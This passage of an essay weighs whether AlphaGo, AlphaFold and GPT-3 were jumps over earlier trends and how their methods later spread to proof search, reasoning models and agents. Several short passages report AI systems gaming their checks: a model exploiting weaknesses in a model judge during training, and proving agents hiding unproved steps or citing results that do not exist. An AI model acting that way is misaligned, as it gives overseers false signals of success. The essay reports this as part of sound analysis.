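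He distinguishes inventions from industries. An invention can appear suddenly, but it usually works badly at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and it turned into an industry as it improved. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for his view, and he puts them near the outer limit of what is plausible. Even so, the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for roughly a third of the world's spending on munitions.

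Go was at the other extreme, since so few people had worked on Go programs that a well-funded newcomer could make a lot of progress quickly. By 2021 Christiano thought deep learning had become an industry, where a new idea increasingly helped about as much as a modest increase in model size.

Yudkowsky replies that people can always find a smooth graph once they know what happened. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its developers get a paper into a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress never changes, but this would not help anyone watching for effects on the world.

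Christiano also responds to Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could make them much better at both. He expects steady progress only in abilities that are being selected for, and he thinks AI companies will select for usefulness. This qualification matters for GPT-3, because OpenAI trained it only to predict text.

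The calculations below all have the same form. Suppose that earlier systems improved by r points a year, and that a new one scores D points more than the best system of T years before. Then it is ahead of the trend by

lead = D / r − T

years. The research group AI Impacts, which has looked for sudden progress in many technologies, concentrates on leads of ten years or more.

### Go

In September 2021, Christiano compared DeepMind's Go programs with the earlier trend. He measured strength in stones, the unit Go players use for handicaps and the gaps between amateur ranks. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was 4 or 5 stones stronger than the programs of 2012, which is close to that trend. DeepMind's best later system was about 8 stones stronger still. After allowing for extra computing power, he estimated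 that it was about five years ahead of the trend.

He then redid the calculation in Elo. Earlier progress was about 200 points a year, and the new system stood about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

He took off at least two years because the new system used more hardware when it played, and a little more because ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. That left 7 to 9 years. But his final guess was about 10 years, which he conceded was a lot more than 5.

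Christiano attributes the 3,200 points to AlphaZero, but they belong to AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives that program a rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts the older program Crazy Stone at about 1,900. AlphaZero played only the weaker version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Go players in the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* put AlphaZero near 4,500, which would make its lead about 8 years before any corrections.

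The same arithmetic works for each version of AlphaGo.

| Program | Date | Elo | Years of earlier progress above Crazy Stone | Lead over the trend, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 6 | 3 years |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 9 | 5 years |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 15 | 10 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 16 | 11 years |

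(These leads assume that the Crazy Stone in DeepMind's chart dates from 2012. DeepMind gives no date. If it was still typical of the best programs in 2015, AlphaGo Zero's lead grows to 14 years.)

Most of AlphaGo's lead over the trend appeared after the match against Lee Sedol. The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* discusses whether progress also jumped inside DeepMind, but the ratings suggest a steep climb instead. The program gained about 2,000 rating points in two years, five times the previous rate, over at least four versions. Progress looked more abrupt to people outside the company because they saw only occasional results.

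Hardware explains a good deal of AlphaGo's early lead, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* on the eve of the Lee Sedol match. He reported that the largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program. The smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than the Go program Crazy Stone and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen, another rival. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 points to over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on a competing program that was also improving quickly.

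Hardware explains less of AlphaGo Zero's lead, because it played on far fewer chips than the version that beat Lee Sedol. Without search, its network rated 3,055, almost as high as the program that beat Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues traced much of the gain to two design changes. Using a residual network, a newer type, added over 600 points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these gains equal about six years of progress at the old rate.

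The residual design came from image recognition, where far more people were working. This fits Christiano's theory well, since a neglected field can jump just by catching up with a busier one. But it would also fit Yudkowsky's view if small changes in design can have large effects.

### The choice of metric

Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress in Go. He asked how the history of chess programs would look if measured in pawn handicaps, and suspected that somebody had searched for a metric that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed difference of 230 Elo, and that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the definition. Switching to Elo with a rate of 200 points a year accounts for only about two years of the difference between Christiano's answers, and the rest came from his corrections.

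The general worry is a good one, though. Changing the scale makes no difference when the old trend already covers the new result, because the trend reaches that level in the same year however one labels the axis. But AlphaGo Zero was far above every earlier program, so somebody had to choose which line to extend. On the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, a post about chess describes an alternative to Elo that makes exactly the same predictions about who will win:

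ExpElo = 10^(Elo / 400)

A gain of 200 Elo a year multiplies ExpElo by about 3.2 each year, and a gain of 3,200 multiplies it by 100 million. Extending the last year's gain in ExpElo in a straight line would imply that AlphaGo Zero arrived about 146 million years early. This is absurd, but nothing in the rules of Go makes Elo a better scale than ExpElo. The best argument for Elo is that people adopted it for other reasons long before anyone was arguing about AI. The US Chess Federation, for example, divides players into classes that are each 200 Elo wide.

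The choice of starting period can also affect whether a result looks early or late. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted a superhuman program in four years, a year before AlphaGo's victory. In Christiano's figures, the best humans were at about 3,600, and a program that started at 1,900 in 2012 and gained 200 points a year would have caught them around the middle of 2020, about four years after AlphaGo's victory.

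Progress in Go had been uneven. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method let programs use the extra power. Someone who extrapolated from the few years after that would expect superhuman play sooner than someone who used the average rate over three decades.

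Brundage used Yamashita's forecast to argue that the experts whom AlphaGo surprised had relied on intuition. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had thought a win was another decade away, while the games researcher Michael Bowling had said about a year before the match that it would take at most five years. Brundage himself estimated that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of schedule. That was reasonable in March 2016, but too low for what DeepMind had built by the end of 2017. DeepMind beat the best humans not much earlier than a careful forecaster might have expected, but its later systems were far stronger than those players.

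### Chess

Chess had attracted much more effort than Go, so Christiano's theory predicts smoother progress in chess. Consistent with this, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings came from a Swedish association's tests on standard hardware. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. It came when the association moved some programs to much faster computers, just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, appeared.

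AlphaZero is not in that series, but its lead in chess was small. Princeton CITP estimates that chess engines normally gain about 50 Elo a year, and puts Stockfish near 3,400 and AlphaZero perhaps at 3,500. That 100-point gap equals about two years of progress, and the score of the 1,000-game match between the two engines implies a gap of only about one year.

DeepMind applied nearly the same method to both games at about the same time, and got a lead of around ten years in the neglected game and one or two in the popular one. But chess programs had little room left to improve, so the comparison is not a clean natural experiment. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and games last 50 moves. At least half of its games then contain no mistakes. Against a perfect opponent, it draws those games and at worst loses the rest, so it scores at least 25%, which puts it less than 200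 Elo points below perfection.

Princeton CITP estimates that perfect play would rate around 3,600, based on research into how often the top programs make mistakes. If that is right, even a flawless program in 2017 would have been only four years ahead of Stockfish, so a ten-year jump was impossible however much or little anyone had invested in chess. The steady progress of the preceding decades, when programs still had plenty of room to improve, is much better evidence for Christiano than AlphaZero's small lead.

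The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) also ranks the Go and shogi results above the chess result, partly because AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,500 points above the best humans. The shogi lead of about 400 points over the champion program looks large, but converting it into years of progress would require a record of earlier shogi programs like the one for chess.

Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion about the trend in chess, and pointed out that DeepMind had been aiming for generality and simpler code more than strength. A graph of chess ratings doesn't measure either of those, and nobody had kept a yearly measure of generality on which AlphaZero could have stood out.

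In both chess and Go, programs took decades to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play, rather than surpassing people as soon as they could play at all. This took about 49 years in chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, and more than 30 years in Go, according to Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

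### Proteins

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds protein prediction systems himself, compared the first AlphaFold with its field's earlier progress in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, written just after the 2018 contest. He used the mean GDT_TS score on the hardest category of proteins, those with new kinds of shape, and counted the average improvement between contests from 2012 to 2016 as one normal round of progress. AlphaFold's advance was worth about 1.8 rounds. Contests are two years apart, so this was about 3.6 years of progress in two, which put AlphaFold about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. The runner-up had improved by almost exactly one round.

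AlQuraishi told readers to take this with "a mountainful of salt". There had been almost no progress for about ten years before 2012, so a longer baseline would have made AlphaFold look much further ahead. He calculated that the mean score would reach about 85 by 2022 if the new trend continued. But he saw no real reason to expect it to continue without new ideas, and he warned that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

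Two years later, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold 2's results with his expectations from 2018:

| What he expected in 2018 | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 | 2022 | 92.4 in 2020 |
| Scores above 90 for most proteins | Late 2020s | Reached in 2020 |
| Median backbone error of 4 ångströms | 2022 | 1.6 ångströms in 2020 |

He described the expectation in the middle row as another ten years of work. That would have meant about 2028, so AlphaFold 2 was roughly eight years early. He compared it to having 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012, also an eight-year gap.

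This is weaker evidence than the Go calculation. AlQuraishi says he never wrote down his forecast of scores above 90, so the evidence is one specialist's memory, recorded after a result that astonished him. Nobody can replace that memory with a calculation from his two posts, because the 2018 figures are means for the hardest proteins and the 2020 figure is a median for all the proteins.

Other details suggest that he is not exaggerating much. When he first heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score would be about 80. The next best group in 2020 scored roughly what his old forecast implied, so the rest of the field had progressed about as he expected. The proteins were also harder than in the previous few contests, and only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70.

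His explanation for the mistake matters more to a forecaster than the exact number of years. Specialists working on an engineering problem know which pieces they need but may lack the resources. In a scientific problem they don't know how to get to a solution, and it might take a year or a century. He thinks predicting the shape of a single protein was still a scientific problem until 2020, and that it turned out to be easier than people had thought. Trends are a poor guide to such problems because the rate of past progress is weak evidence of whether anyone is about to find the missing idea.

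AlphaFold 2 fits Christiano's theory less well than Go does. Protein prediction was hardly neglected, as academic groups had been competing in the contest since 1994. They did lack DeepMind's engineers and computing power, and AlQuraishi attributed about half of the 2018 gain to sophisticated engineering. But if the arrival of a well-funded newcomer were the whole explanation, the biggest jump would probably have come in 2018, when DeepMind arrived. It came in 2020, with a new design, though DeepMind may also have put much more effort into its second attempt.

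### GPT-3 and sudden abilities

GPT-3's loss, the measure OpenAI had trained it to improve, was close to the value extrapolated from smaller models. But that trend relates loss to computation, not to years, so if a company suddenly spends a hundred times more, progress can look like a jump when plotted by date. When Yudkowsky asked whether any metric would capture the change people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Christiano replied that spending a hundred times more was also a lot more money. Predicting when GPT-3 would arrive would have required a forecast of budgets as well as a scaling law.

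Some abilities improved much more sharply than the loss fell. On three-digit addition, accuracy hardly rose with size among the smaller models, then climbed steeply to 80.2% for the full model. People disagree about whether such a jump reflects a real change in the model or the way the test is scored.

The scoring explanation is simple. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a k-digit answer right with probability

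P = q^k

For four-digit answers, a steady improvement in q then looks like this:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 81% |

In the right-hand column, the ability is almost absent and then appears suddenly, but a researcher who counted correct digits would have expected it.

GPT-3's own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The model scored 80.2% on four-digit answers, which implies that it got about 95% of digits right. Adding two five-digit numbers usually gives a six-digit answer, and with the same accuracy on each digit, GPT-3 should have got about 72% of those right. It got 9 to 10%. Digits evidently became harder to get right in longer sums, probably because there was more carrying to do, and the formula doesn't account for this.

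Another explanation is the way numbers are encoded. GPT-3 receives text as tokens, which can split a number into uneven chunks and split another number of the same length differently. The model has to work out which digits each chunk stands for before it can add them, and the addition itself is then fairly easy. If so, the jump was real but specific to OpenAI's text encoding, and a model that receives one digit at a time should improve more smoothly and succeed at a smaller size.

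A jump caused by scoring may still matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a customer won't pay for a partly correct answer. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like a self-driving car that can handle 99% of situations. Christiano thought the much bigger limitation was that GPT-3 was still "really dumb", a problem that better models could gradually fix.

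OpenAI also wasn't optimising GPT-3 for arithmetic, so Christiano's theory allows that ability to change quickly. The GPT-3 results therefore don't contradict the theory, but this exception makes it less reassuring, because developers train general models on one objective and then find out what else they can do. Any of those other abilities could appear with little warning. Christiano can reasonably expect smoother progress on valuable skills, because companies will start to measure them and train for them directly.

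### What forecasters had expected

Yudkowsky claimed that the sort of person who found Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds convincing got "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. A reader loosely tested this claim against the record of the forecasting website Metaculus, because its users tended to agree with Christiano.

| Result | What Metaculus users had forecast | How surprised they were |
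|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | About a 30% chance that a program would beat a top player in 2016, rising to 90% after the news about Fan Hui; 64% for AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol | Somewhat |
| GPT-3 | Large growth in the size of models; too much progress in 2019 on a standard test of text prediction | No clear sign of surprise |
| AlphaFold 2 | From early 2019, more than an 80% chance of a breakthrough by 2031 | By the date, probably, but not by the breakthrough |

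The record is too thin to show much. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the first Go question opened, which makes the 30% forecast less impressive. The mistake about text prediction came mostly from a badly designed question, and no question covered anything like GPT-3's range of skills. AlphaFold 2 did not strictly meet the site's definition of a breakthrough. Still, these forecasters do not seem to have ruled the results out.

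Christiano also objected to the claim because AlphaGo had not surprised him much and GPT-3 was far closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that it is important to say such things in advance, and credited Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, with doing so for GPT-2 and GPT-3. That point is fair, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky, who had not predicted AlphaGo.

Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about technology. If Yudkowsky thinks trends break more often, he should give a higher probability to a break in any particular trend, and over many questions one of them would do better. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprises a 20% chance, Christiano gives each 5%, and none of them happens. The evidence then favours Christiano by

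(0.95 / 0.80)⁵ ≈ 2.4

to one. That is not much for five questions, and the two of them struggled to find even that many on which they clearly disagreed. Yudkowsky expected trends to hold in most years too, and cared less than Christiano about quantities such as investment and revenue. They did find one good test in the Mathematical Olympiad, where Yudkowsky gave AI a much better chance of an early gold medal.

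### Which results were jumps

| Result | Metric | Lead over earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Elo in Go | About 5 years, some of it from hardware |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Elo in Go | About 10 years, by Christiano's best guess |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Elo in chess | 1 to 2 years, with room for about 4 |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | Mean GDT_TS on new kinds of shape | 1.6 years |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Median GDT_TS | About 8 years, by one expert's expectation |
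| GPT-3, 2020 | Loss for a given amount of computation | None |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Exact answers in arithmetic | A sharp rise with size, but no yearly trend to compare |

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 were jumps by the main measure of their fields, although only AlphaGo Zero comes near AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. Christiano can explain most of the Go result by the lack of earlier effort, but only part of the protein result. GPT-3 is the most like a general system of the three and shows the least sign of a jump in overall performance. That supports Christiano's view if developers reach AGI by improving systems like GPT-3. If AGI needs a new idea, building it is closer to AlQuraishi's scientific problem, and the smooth curves for language models are little help in predicting when someone will solve it.

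## Whether the methods worked beyond their first tasks

The size of a jump in performance matters less to a forecaster if the method works on only one kind of problem. Marcus suspected in 2018 that AlphaZero's method was limited in this way, but nobody could check at the time. Researchers have since tried to extend all three methods, with very different results.

### Learning the rules

AlphaZero needed the rules of each game to work out which position follows from each move. In 2019 DeepMind removed part of this requirement with MuZero, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe. MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but through a model of the game that it has learned. The model has three parts:

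s⁰ = h(observations)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns recent positions or screen images into an internal state, s⁰, which is a list of numbers. For each imagined action a, g gives the next internal state and any immediate reward r. Then f, like AlphaZero's network, gives move probabilities p and an expected result v. The internal state does not have to resemble a board. DeepMind trained the three functions together to predict p, v and r up to five steps ahead, so MuZero learned only what it needed to choose actions.

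MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind also trained it on 57 Atari video games, where programs that planned ahead had previously done badly, and it beat the previous best program on 42 of them. In Go, MuZero's learned model of the game worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect model, even in ten-second searches, which were about a hundred times longer than those used in training.

Planning during play helped much less in Atari. The gains levelled off at around 100 simulated lines of play, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for these games. MuZero played well even with almost no search. Search mattered more in training. On Ms. Pac-Man, a version trained without it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

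MuZero still needed a simulator to practise in, because the real game had to supply the next screen and the score after every action. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that used a hundredth as many frames still scored about seven times as high as human testers on the median game. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped the method would extend to real-world problems that have no perfect simulator. However, most jobs involve both chance events, which they left for later work, and hidden information, which they did not address in games.

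### A proof checker in place of the rules

Mathematics is more like a board game than most work is. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step of a proof is code that a program can check. The statements still to prove are like a position on the board, and a proof step is like a move. Lean determines exactly which statements are left after each step, and the prover wins when none are left.

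Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) presents AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Proving theorems involves no opponent to play against, so DeepMind needed a supply of problems. It used its general language model, Gemini, to translate about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each one and learned from every proof that Lean accepted, so nobody had to supply the solutions.

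At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

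AlphaProof was evidence that AlphaZero's method could work far from board games, but general language models soon needed it much less. In 2026 DeepMind built a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini drafts a proof and can use AlphaProof to fill the gaps. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that the system solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. When tested on those nine, a basic version with only Gemini and Lean also solved them all, though it cost more on the harder ones. This test can't show whether the basic version would have found the same nine among the 353, or how much more that search would have cost.

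In *h1*, a Meta study dated 30 October 2026, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues connected general language models to Lean through a simple loop. The model edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, with no prescribed plan or tree search. AlphaProof's published score on 100 research problems with known solutions is 50. In the loop, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched that score with a spending limit of about 30 cents a problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. When both systems used the same language model, the loop did at least as well as the full AlphaProof Nexus on five open Erdős problems, for less money.

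Moalla and colleagues call this a "bitter lesson", after Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. AlphaZero is one of the best-known examples of Sutton's argument, but here its descendant, AlphaProof, is the system that was beaten. AlphaProof is older than the models that beat it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the methods.

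Lean remained essential in all of these systems. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their agent often hid the whole difficulty of a problem in one unproved step, or relied on "established" results that did not exist. Lean rejected such proofs, but it can only check a proof against the statement somebody wrote down. The Meta system produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, a proven theorem, because the Lean version had left out a condition. People can correct a mistake like that fairly easily in mathematics, but it would be much harder to write down exactly what counts as a good business decision.

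### Practice with checkable answers

Developers have also brought AlphaZero's kind of practice into general language models, mostly without the tree search. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give an unusually full account. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained on ordinary text and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could mark. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. The weight on answer i was

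Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where rᵢ is the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every answer equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Practice of this kind therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

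The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was given no human examples of reasoning at this stage. Its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write much longer answers, checking its work and trying other approaches, though nobody had trained it specifically to do that.

| System | What determines the result of a step | Source of practice | What marks the attempt | Tree search |
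|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules | Games against itself | The rules | Yes |
| MuZero | A learned model | Play in the real game | The result or the game's score | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Lean | Translated maths problems | Lean | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No separate model | Questions with known answers or tests | A program that compares answers or runs code | No |

DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style tree search but could not get the model to keep improving through it. A language model has far more possible continuations at each step than a chess player has moves, and it is hard to train a network to judge a half-finished argument. Whether tree search can help train language models is still an open question. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that adding it to this kind of training gave the best mathematics results yet for very small models, with 5.7 times less computing time. Those results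 may not hold for the largest models.

The other major difference is that AlphaZero started with random moves, whereas DeepSeek's model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, about 50 times as many as GPT-3. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) raises the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. It compares models before and after such training, giving each the same number of attempts at every problem. The trained models do better with a few attempts, but the original models overtake them with tens or hundreds.

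If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem will solve about 87% of them if it gets 100 attempts at each. Another model might solve 70% of the problems every time and the rest never. The second model is much more useful, although the first can solve more of the problems. The 2025 result suggests that practice had made models reliable without giving them much new ability. AlphaZero's practice clearly gave it new ability, taking it from random play to a level beyond any human. Since the 2025 result, general models have solved problems that no human had solved, but it is difficult to say how much of that ability they already had from their original training.

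Guo and colleagues report that the method stops working on tasks such as writing, for which they could not build a reliable automatic marker. When they used another model as the judge, longer training led their model to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so they used such rewards only for the last 400 steps. Software engineering was also difficult, because each attempt took too long to evaluate.

AlphaZero was a step towards broader ability, though perhaps a less direct one than its admirers expected. Its use of practice and automatic scoring carried over to general models much better than its tree search did. Most work also has no equivalent of its perfect simulator, which let AlphaZero try a move, see exactly what followed and take it back. A manager can't rerun a negotiation, for example, although a programmer can do something similar with a copy of the code.

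### From GPT-3 to systems that act

The models in the previous two parts all descend from GPT-3's approach, which gave them their broad ability. GPT-3 could only continue a text. Its successors still work by continuing a text, but developers have connected them to other software. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the output is added to the model's input before the model continues. When the input gets too long, a model condenses it into notes, and the work continues from those notes.

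In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. By late 2026, successful proofs in Moalla and colleagues' loop took up to 95 hours of active work, and one went through 1,123 rounds of condensed notes.

Guo and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt, one of GPT-3's novelties, consistently made DeepSeek-R1 worse, and they advised users just to describe the problem. This is roughly what one would expect if nostalgebraist was right that the examples mostly helped GPT-3 select among skills it already had, since examples are less useful to a model that follows instructions well.

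Language models have become far better at mathematics since GPT-3, which could rarely add two five-digit numbers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part, which leaves almost no room to measure further gains.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a general-purpose system that solved a prominent, long-standing open problem on its own, using a construction that experts had missed. Timothy Gowers, who had helped to mark AlphaProof's Olympiad answers, judged that the result met the standard of the strongest mathematical journals. A sceptic could attribute the FrontierMath score to training on similar questions, since those problems have definite answers, but original mathematics is harder to explain that way.

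### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC tests are meant to measure the ability to learn something new from little experience, which Chollet thought ordinary benchmarks missed. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored below 1% when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, released this version in March 2026.

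ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each used a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

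| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning scored 34 points higher than Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Access to its earlier work evidently raised this model's score more than extra reasoning did.

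The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. Many news reports compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain. OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled its earlier results. For a forecaster judging what current systems can do, the adapter score is probably the better guide, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and anyone who used Astra for real work would turn these features on.

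ARC Prize had expected even models that solved a game to need far more moves than people. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. This is a serious result by Chollet's standard, because the move count measures how much experience the model needed in each new game. It does not cover the experience the model gained in training, which his formula would also count.

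Even so, ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 covers one narrow format, in which the same action always has the same effect and every game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

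### Research without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS.

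The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had polled beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas resembled those of the human researchers, so their problems began later. The agent working on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. One reviewer called this "proof by example". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

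The agents could ask an AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not change the research design.

These results call for caution because two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. They have not tested GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, and two scores from mid-2026 could soon be out of date at the current rate of progress.

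Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat expert baselines at AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model faster. The agents were weakest at deciding which experiments were worth running and when a question had been properly answered, neither of which can be scored automatically. This difference matters a great deal for forecasts that depend on AI automating research, but nobody knows how much of AI development consists of open-ended questions and how much consists of improving a known score.

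The AI reviewers could become that marker if they can tell good research from bad. Developers could then train agents against their judgements, much as DeepSeek trained its model against known answers. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. DeepSeek's experience with model judges suggests that agents would also learn to exploit the reviewers.

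Of the three milestones, GPT-3 was the clearest step towards broader ability. Models built on its approach can now write proofs, program and do days of experimental work, which few of GPT-3's critics expected. Much of that progress came from tools and from training on automatically scored tasks, both of which developers added to text prediction.

### AlphaFold's successors

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including many drugs, whereas AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins. AlphaFold 3 keeps the table of residue pairs but relies less on the aligned sequences of related proteins. Its new final stage is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The diffusion model starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into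 a plausible structure.

AlphaFold 3 still gives a static picture of molecules that move. Some enzymes are open when nothing is attached to them and closed when something is, but the model predicted the closed shape in both cases. It sometimes makes atoms overlap or produces the mirror image of part of a molecule. Its best results on antibodies, which matter for medicine, required running the model many times and choosing among the predictions. Diffusion also made the model tend to produce a definite structure for stretches of protein that have none. The developers reduced this problem by training it partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which had shown such stretches as loose strands.

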